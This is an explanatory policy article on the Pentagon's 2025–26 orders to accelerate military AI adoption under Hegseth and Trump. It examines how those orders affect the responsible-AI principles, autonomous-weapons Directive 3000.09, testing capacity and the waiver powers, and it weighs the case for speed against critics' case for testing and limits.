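# Pete Hegseth's orders to speed up military AI and their treatment of responsible-AI rules

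## The Pentagon's responsible-AI rules and the orders of 2025

Since Pete Hegseth became US Secretary of Defense in January 2025, he and President Donald Trump have rewritten many of the rules for how the military buys, tests and uses artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that the earlier rules slowed adoption. Critics reply that many of those rules set the tests and limits that commanders rely on to know whether a system works. Part of the dispute is over what the old rules required of the people building AI systems, and which of those rules the new orders changed.

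The Pentagon, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, already uses AI in many ways. Officials counted 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Maven, a project begun in 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video for analysts. Other uses include automatic target recognition and AI agents.

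### Responsible AI before 2025

"Responsible AI" is the Defense Department's name for its programme to make its AI systems lawful, tested and trustworthy. The programme began in Trump's first term. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had spent 15 months developing. The department said in its announcement that the principles applied both in and out of combat.

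The five words are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" keeps people answerable for developing, deploying and using AI, and "equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. The other three meant more work for a programme office, the team that develops or buys a system. "Traceable" required it to keep data sources, methods and design documents in a form others could audit. "Reliable" required it to write down what the system was for, then test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system was in service. "Governable" required the system to have a way to detect unintended consequences and a way for people to switch it off. None of the five set an error rate, a deadline or an approving official, so how demanding they were depended on whoever applied them.

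Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and added six "foundational tenets" for implementing them: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. Much of this was work for headquarters, but two tenets applied more directly to programme offices. Under requirements validation, the document stating what a new system must do was to include responsible-AI requirements. Warfighter trust called for training and for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback.

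In June 2022 the department issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The military services and defence agencies had to find the money and people for their share, and one of the first tasks they completed was naming a responsible-AI lead. Programme offices would mostly have dealt with the Pathway through that person and through tools such as the voluntary toolkit of worksheets that the department released in 2023. The Pathway's stated rationale was speed. According to the GAO's summary, trust and accuracy would overcome hesitancy and so hasten adoption, which is close to the opposite of the charge that Hegseth's side now makes. The GAO also found problems with how the department carried out the Pathway.

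The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title that also refers to the officer's staff, led this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office back to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center of 2018, which sat under the chief information officer and coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Hicks replaced the center with the CDAO in a December 2021 memorandum and had the new office report directly to the deputy secretary. Its 2022 job description included both writing policy and removing barriers to AI adoption. It issued guidance and offered training and digital services, but left implementation to the military services and agencies. In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that late founding documents had left the office's role unclear, according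 to the trade site ExecutiveGov, so some programme offices may have been unsure what the CDAO expected of them.

Weapons faced stricter rules under DOD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which updated a 2012 policy. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must go through realistic testing, however the department buys them.

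Most fully autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place and the three decide again. In the earlier round they check, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders exercise judgment over force;
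- the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its operator intended, or else stop or ask for more input;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- plans exist for testing and for consistency with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

They accept plans in the earlier round but want demonstrations in the later one. In the later round, they also look for operator training, monitoring procedures, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it doesn't work as intended.

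Several kinds of system do not need the senior review. The directive does not cover cyber tools or unarmed drones. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review, along with supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at materiel such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the requirements in the directive's separate testing section. Neither the 2012 version of the directive nor the 2023 version bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

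It is hard to say how much delay the senior review ever caused. Human Rights Watch (2023) cite a 2019 congressional report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems. Few programmes may have needed the review, some may have designed their weapons to avoid it, or the department may have withheld the results.

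### The White House orders

Trump's first move on AI was to revoke Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. He did so on inauguration day, 20 January 2025, as part of a long list of revocations. The revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out.

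Executive Order 14179, signed three days later and printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was meant to do that. Trump told three White House advisers to review every policy and action "taken pursuant to" the revoked order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Esper adopted the Pentagon's principles in 2020, the Pathway followed in 2022, and Hicks approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. All three predate Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, so they were not actions taken under it, and neither the revocation nor the review cancelled them.

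The review did cover one military rule, NSM-25, the national security memorandum on AI that Biden issued in October 2024, as his 2023 order had called for. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessment, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" ones. Trump left these rules in place throughout Hegseth's first year. On 5 June 2026, he replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, which Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported as a push for faster adoption.

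The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two further memos on 3 April 2025 that commentators sometimes mistake for military policy. The main one, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced a Biden memo, M-24-10, and does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. By statute, that category includes intelligence work, command and control of forces, equipment integral to a weapon, and systems critical to military missions, but not routine business software such as payroll and personnel systems. M-25-21 can therefore cover a Pentagon hiring tool but not a targeting aid. The Biden memos had the same exclusion, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), so replacing them changed nothing for weapons.

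For the systems it covers, M-25-21 kept more of the Biden-era rules than its title suggests. Biden's team had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety; OMB merged them into "high-impact AI". Agencies must test such systems before deployment, write impact assessments, and stop using systems that do not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only after a written assessment of that system, and the agency must publish a summary. Brookings found the continuity with the Biden memos more striking than the change. Officials described the new memos differently. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's lag largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

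M-25-21 excluded national security systems, but in a footnote OMB pointed agencies to the policies that did govern those systems, including the Pentagon's Pathway and Directive 3000.09. Ten weeks after Order 14179, Trump's budget office was still treating both as in force.

The companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI and replaced Biden's M-24-18. Titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), it emphasizes competition, American products and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. It bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The law firm Hunton notes in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* that this memo too exempts AI bought as a component of a national security system.

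The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 included a section on driving AI adoption within the Department of Defense. It recommended a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, a list of priority workflows to automate, and agreements giving the department priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency. These recommendations did not repeal any Pentagon rule. Elsewhere the plan called on the department to keep refining its responsible-AI frameworks and toolkits, so official White House policy that summer was still to improve the responsible-AI programme.

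### Hegseth's orders

Hegseth's own 2025 orders hardly mentioned AI ethics, but they changed the system around it: how the department buys things, who tests them, and who is in charge.

On 6 March, Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for acquiring software for both business systems and weapons. The pathway was created in 2020 to deliver software in short cycles. He also made two flexible contracting methods the default on that route, so that commercial firms could compete without the usual federal contract procedures. The order did not loosen Directive 3000.09, whose testing requirements apply regardless of the acquisition route.

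The order of 27 May affected testing more directly. Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, from about 94 government staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant functions that no statute required, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office's duties under Directive 3000.09 did not change, but it had about half as many government staff to carry them out. The director still approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes, evaluates whether those weapons have met the standard, and sets what data the services must collect after fielding.

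On 10 July, Hegseth rescinded policies that he said had restricted the buying and use of drones. He had the services account for small drones as consumables rather than durable property, and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal year 2026. Officers with this buying authority still needed the senior review before fielding a drone that chose and attacked its own targets. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth moved control back toward the centre in mid-2026 by creating a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership.

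Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, rather than Hegseth, signed the order that moved the CDAO. On 14 August he placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, citing the Action Plan's call for adoption. He wrote that the aim was to unify AI strategy, development and implementation to deliver capabilities faster. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought it signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". The concern had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology and once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered that its director report directly to the secretary. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy,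 who like Shanahan has a stake in the question, disagreed. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that working under the department's technology chief had let the office move "much more quickly".

The CDAO was also losing people. Politico reported in April 2025 that nearly all of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists within the CDAO, was resigning under pressure from Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation. Doug Matty, who took over as CDAO that spring, had left by the end of the year. The Defense Digital Service resignations came months before Feinberg's memorandum, so the realignment cannot have caused them, but both the resignations and the realignment left the office responsible for the Pathway with less experience.

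Hegseth's last and broadest order, on 7 November, renamed the acquisition system the "Warfighting Acquisition System" and put portfolio acquisition executives in charge of groups of related programmes, with more freedom to trade cost and performance for speed. It also gave priority to commercial products. In the accompanying speech, he said he would rather have an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands now than a perfect one stuck in testing. This went further than the order. The law still required testing, but Hegseth had plainly signalled to programme managers that they should favour speed.

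The table gives the position in December 2026. "Standing" means that no later order has publicly replaced the instrument.

| Instrument | Date | Did it reach military systems? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | Yes, in combat and outside it | Standing |
| The Pathway | June 2022 | Yes | Standing, though Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in January 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Yes, for weapons | Standing |
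| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Indirectly, through NSM-25 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| NSM-25 | October 2024 | Yes | NSPM-11 replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14179 | 23 January 2025 | Only rules made under Order 14110 | Standing |
| Software order | 6 March 2025 | Yes | Standing |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | 3 April 2025 | No, only systems outside national security | Standing |
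| Test office cut | 27 May 2025 | Yes, through staffing | Standing |
| Drone order | 10 July 2025 | Yes | Standing, with a single manager since mid-2026 |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Yes, as recommendations | Standing |
| CDAO realignment | 14 August 2025 | Yes, through oversight | Standing |
| Acquisition order | 7 November 2025 | Yes | Standing |

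## The case for speed and the orders of 2026

Hegseth's orders of 2025 changed how the Pentagon buys and oversees technology. On 9 January 2026 he issued a six-page memorandum specifically on AI, titled "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and explained why it should accept more risk to get there. In June, Trump issued NSPM-11, which extended the push to the intelligence agencies and ordered a rewrite of the rules on autonomous weapons.

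### The argument for speed

Hegseth's case for speed starts from how quickly companies release better AI models, while many of the department's procedures date from an era of slower hardware and older information technology. A model that spends a year in those procedures is out of date by the time troops use it. Policies age quickly too. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that officials write a policy and find six months later that new inventions have made it outdated.

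Hegseth wants units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The argument is that a military that waits for a finished product learns little about how it performs in use, while its rivals improve theirs several times. On this view, delay can kill people just as a faulty system can, but those deaths are harder to trace to a cause. Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

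Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. If he meant that, he was accepting that some military AI will behave in ways nobody wanted. In Pentagon offices, it can also mean getting everyone to agree before acting, which would make the sentence a much milder complaint about the time spent reaching agreement. The surrounding lines are about cycle times and adoption rates, so they don't show which meaning he intended.

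Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make a more detailed case from outside government in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They write that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, but most still depend on a radio link that jamming or terrain can cut. A single strike by a small piloted drone can require three to six people to carry out, and more autonomy would free those people and keep them further from the fighting. They also cite an F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement.

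Their evidence supports Hegseth less clearly than their conclusion does. They write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They blame America's lag on grand top-down concepts and on software that each service builds separately, not on ethics rules or testing. They also want the US military to experiment in its own training exercises and to evaluate how its systems behave and fail as it gives them more autonomy. A reader can accept nearly all of their case for urgency and still want the department to do more testing than it does now.

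Hegseth did not estimate either of the risks he compared, and the balance between them surely differs from one use to another. A chatbot that drafts a poor memo wastes someone's afternoon, while a mistake by an AI agent that helps choose targets can kill people and may be impossible to reverse. The strategy applies the same preference for speed to both kinds of tool.

### How the strategy works

Hegseth built the strategy around seven pace-setting projects:

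- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up AI-based simulation.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** applies AI to deterrence.
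- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial models to the department's three million staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with real users within six months, by 9 July 2026. He also gave every service, combatant command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same model. The CDAO ranks those projects by "speed and impact".

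Hegseth told the CDAO to track how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy AI and complete an operational cycle, how much people use the tools, and what difference the tools make to missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on the usage and impact figures. A good measure of mission impact would detect a tool that often fails, but Hegseth did not ask for error rates or accident counts. Project leaders therefore have a stronger reason to deploy early than to look for faults.

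Another target requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. The 30-day limit applies to each new model. Hegseth set no date for having the arrangement in place and did not say how much testing should fit into the 30 days. It is unclear how often the department has met the target. In June, five months after the strategy, Trump was still ordering defence and intelligence officials to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to the national security workforce, which suggests that the gap persisted in at least part of the government.

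The CDAO also had 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for "model objectivity". It is unclear whether it met that deadline. Hegseth objected to models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, but he did not explain how to measure objectivity or who would judge disputed answers. He made objectivity "a primary procurement criterion", as he did the 30-day target, but did not give the same rank to reliability in the conditions where troops would use a model.

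The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had until 8 July, 180 days after the memorandum, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies usually publish usage policies that forbid certain applications, but under the clause a supplier may not bar the military from any use that the law permits. The department, Congress and the courts would set the limits instead of the company. Supporters can fairly say that elected officials and their appointees should make such decisions. But the clause refers to law, not to the department's own policies. Those policies still bind military users, but the department can change them without asking the supplier.

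Officials began pressing for these terms well before July. In February and March they took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two of its limits. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Neither event proves that every AI contract included the clause by the deadline. The immediate effect on weapons may have been small. The department is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

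### What Hegseth counted as an obstacle

Hegseth dealt with bureaucratic delay and with "responsible AI" in separate passages of the Department of War strategy. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he called for the removal of blockers to:

- data sharing;
- authorizations to operate (ATOs), the formal security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network;
- test and evaluation, and certification;
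- contracting;
- hiring and talent management.

He ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He did not mention the AI Ethical Principles or the Pathway there.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles to testing or saw testing itself as an obstacle. A blocker to data sharing is something that impedes it, so a blocker to testing could be something like a shortage of test ranges, and removing it would mean more or faster tests. But the phrase "other policies" implies that the items before it, including testing, are themselves policies that slow things down. His instruction to approach risk "as if we were at war" favours the second reading, and a programme manager in a hurry would probably adopt it.

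His proposals for ATOs are easier to interpret. He asked for rapid reciprocity, meaning one office accepts a security approval another has already granted. This removes duplicate work without necessarily lowering the standard, if the two networks and uses are similar.

In the passage on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth instead attacked diversity programmes, ideological tuning and suppliers' usage limits. He did not claim that the department's existing responsible-AI work had delayed any system, or argue against auditable records, reliability testing or the ability to switch a system off. His criticism bears most on the "equitable" principle, which covers unintended bias. Even there he objected to what he called ideology, and a department could still check whether a system recognizes some people less accurately than others.

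At the end of the passage, Hegseth told the CDAO to make sure that all existing AI policy guidance "aligns with the directives laid out in this memorandum". That guidance includes the Pathway and the voluntary toolkit, so both have to align with a memorandum that puts speed first. How much the CDAO changes the guidance will probably matter more than the heading about utopian idealism.

In a speech at SpaceX's site in Texas on 12 January, Hegseth said that the department would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and that its AI "will not be woke". Together with his complaints about bureaucracy, these lines could leave the impression that ethics rules had slowed the military down. He did not make that argument in the memorandum.

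Some press coverage also confuses suppliers' restraints with the department's own. Arms Control Today described the "any lawful use" requirement and then wrote that the order implied a reassessment of the department's previous restraints. The requirement removes only the suppliers' restraints. The inference about the department's own rules is reasonable, but the evidence for it is in the alignment instruction and the passage about blockers.

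### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth had Michael set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to "waive non-statutory requirements", which are rules made by the department or elsewhere in the executive branch rather than by Congress. The board can also pass a problem to more senior officials for immediate resolution. Hegseth did not say who sits on the board, what evidence it needs, how long its waivers last or whether it must publish them. He also did not attach the conditions that M-25-21 sets for waivers on civilian systems.

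The board can waive rules the department made for itself in the Pathway, such as writing responsible-AI requirements into the document that specifies what a new system must do. It may not even need to, since the CDAO can rewrite the guidance. But the board cannot cancel related work that Congress requires. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, parts of which the Institute for Law & AI has analysed, requires the department to develop a framework for assessing its AI models.

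On a plain reading of Hegseth's memorandum, the board can waive any part of Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy. But the directive has its own, narrower procedure, under which the deputy secretary grants waivers and the testing section cannot be waived. Hegseth did not say whether the board's general power overrides this procedure. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. He is also responsible for the board that might excuse a programme from that approval.

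Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law does not forbid waivers. It also refers to waivers "under" the directive, so the department could argue that the requirement does not apply to a waiver under the January strategy. That reading would be strained, because the law's purpose is to keep Congress informed, but the text does not rule it out.

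The board cannot waive operational testing that a statute requires. Federal law, for example, bars a major weapons programme from moving to full-rate production before it has completed operational testing. The board could waive department rules on how programmes plan and document those tests, as long as the programmes still complied with the law. An AI tool that the department buys as software or as a service may fall outside the statutory rules for major programmes, in which case most of its testing would depend on policies that the board can waive. The law therefore protects testing more reliably for large, slow hardware programmes than for the quickly changing software that Hegseth most wants to speed up.

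### NSPM-11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He wrote that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and left the government dependent on single vendors. He did not identify the rules he meant or give an example of a delayed system. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House also charged that Biden's NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum.

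The new policy's four pillars include "adoption", "adaptation" and "accountability". Adoption calls for removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Adaptation favours commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers. Accountability keeps commanders and agency heads answerable for how they use AI, and forbids using it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

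The "assurance" pillar fits least well with the idea that the administration simply wants fewer rules. It requires every AI system the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined each word. A robust system, for instance, keeps performing when conditions differ from those its designers planned for, and a controllable one lets people monitor its results and take corrective action. These requirements overlap with two of the Pentagon's 2020 principles, "reliable" and "governable". Agencies must also carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but the stated aims of that work mostly concern security and dependable operation and do not include protecting civilians.

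Assurance also covers control over suppliers, where Trump went further than the January clause. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Officials are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

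Trump set several deadlines that bear on testing and limits:

| Task | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Defense secretary | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September 2026 |
| Draw up a computing roadmap that includes an AI test range, if funds allow | White House science adviser and OMB | 3 September 2026 |
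| Submit standard methods for testing national security AI | Defense secretary, through the National Security Agency's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, defense secretary and National Security Agency's director | 3 October 2026 |

The governance policy could be the most important of these for ordinary military AI. Trump asked its drafters to follow the rules for civilian systems, such as those in memo M-25-21, as closely as is appropriate. Following them closely would bring the memo's testing and impact assessments into intelligence and command systems, but the drafters could use the phrase "to the extent appropriate" to leave most of them out.

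The timing left fewer safeguards in place, at least for the summer. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" at once, but gave officials 90 days to write the replacement. The Pentagon's own policies stayed in force in the meantime, but nothing immediately replaced the Biden framework's government-wide requirements.

*Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". This captures the memorandum's priorities fairly but its text less accurately, because Trump makes testing mandatory and asks for common testing methods. The effect of that requirement largely depends on whether the methods are ready before the systems they are meant to test.

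### The revision of Directive 3000.09

Trump said little about what the new directive should contain. It must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the four pillars. He did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the senior review, the current testing standards or the requirement for human judgment over the use of force.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the department would manage the risks of a quick rewrite. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised a risk that has had less attention, which is that an accident in an allied country could lead its government to restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that the US had fielded too hastily. Gallego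 asked for answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One of his questions was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops autonomous systems, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the budget request for it in fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion.

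Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official under Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

A department official tried to reassure the same outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That misdescribes the 2023 text, which does not require a human in the loop. If Hegseth wrote that requirement into the new directive, he would tighten the policy considerably.

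Others want the revision to cover more systems. Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs drones, even when it is not part of a munition. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the department extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". The bill also has a section on deploying AI models rapidly, so the committee's members evidently saw no contradiction between moving faster and extending the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update to the existing definitions.

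The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December, no one had publicly reported that Hegseth had issued the revision or that he had missed the deadline. He may have issued it without publishing it, or the department may still be working on it. The 2023 directive therefore remains the only version the public can read.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill does not define that judgment, so the department would keep much of its present freedom to interpret the phrase. But the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive these provisions if they became law.

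## The case for keeping tests and limits

Critics of the new orders make two arguments that people often confuse. In the first, they accept Hegseth's goal of getting AI into use quickly and argue that testing helps achieve it, because commanders use systems they trust. In the second, they argue that some limits on military AI are worth keeping even if they slow adoption. Better testing might satisfy a critic who worries about reliability, but not one who objects to mass surveillance however well the software works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised both kinds of concern in its dispute with the Pentagon, which is still in the courts.

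### Whether testing speeds adoption

The Pathway argued in 2022 that trust would speed adoption. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (August 2025), Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz made a similar argument, calling the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". They wrote that concern about military uses of AI sometimes delays its spread, and that this concern overlooks the Pentagon's existing oversight and accountability rules.

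Their best example is CJADC2, a CDAO-led programme to modernize the military's operations centres. It went from widespread criticism to a first working version in 18 months, and to global deployment six months later. They credit validated tools for this, but also changes in process and engineers working directly with users, so it is hard to tell how much the validation contributed. Hegseth could cite the same programme in favour of quick trials with troops. Most of the article is a complaint about the CDAO's demotion, and they close by urging the Pentagon to "push the go button".

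Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, make a fuller version of the argument, with seven months of the January strategy to look back on. Jordan Kane worked for the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They call the removal of old barriers "long overdue". Their complaint is that the department did not then build the capacity to evaluate what it was adopting:

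- The CDAO's Responsible AI Office began work on clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order.
- The operational test office, which Hegseth had cut in 2025, dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models.
- On 1 May the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in people or facilities to evaluate them.

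A waiver can remove a form or a signature, but it cannot supply a missing engineer.

Kane and Chaudhry also separate two checks that Hegseth listed together as sources of delay. They would speed up security accreditation, which establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on, by giving provisional approvals to models that change every few months. They would not relax capability evaluation, which establishes whether the software does what its supplier promises and how it fails. Someone can therefore agree with Hegseth about accreditation and still disagree with him about testing.

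Two of their criticisms of NSPM-11 do not match its text. They write that Trump did not identify an office responsible for assurance, but he told the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up standard test methods. They also write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that target comes from Hegseth's January strategy. A narrower criticism still holds. Trump said who must write the methods but not who must run the tests on each new model, and he provided no money for the tests.

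The claim that the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks also needs qualifying. In its litigation with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave evidence that the department and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The government did not rebut this. The evidence doesn't show how demanding the tests are, but the department evidently has some capacity to test models itself.

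The harder problem is that whether testing speeds adoption depends on how troops respond to an unreliable tool. Kane and Chaudhry write that operators bypass systems they don't trust, but they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations, which they think fluent models make worse. Both can happen. If troops would notice that a tool is unreliable and stop using it, testing and fixing it first would speed adoption. If they would trust it anyway, skipping the tests would get it into use sooner, and mistakes would appear later. The case for testing is arguably stronger in the second situation, but it rests on safety rather than speed.

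The administration replies that it wants testing too. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11 promises secure and reliable systems and responsible use. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to test and evaluation, among other things, "are now treated as operational risks". That wording suggests he wanted to remove obstacles to testing, though the January strategy invites a harsher reading. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, who has since left that post, believes speed and safeguards are compatible. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he describes NSPM-11 as treating them as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off", but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

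Hegseth ties funding to how much people use a tool, so a tool that troops distrust should lose its money without any central office having to judge it. This works for software whose errors users can see, such as a program that drafts contracts, but it works badly for a targeting aid, whose users may never learn that it was wrong.

### Limits that may be worth the delay

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, defends limits on AI for their own sake, without arguing that they save time. EPIC objects that Trump rescinded Biden's framework of banned and high-impact uses and told agencies to respect civil liberties without telling them how.

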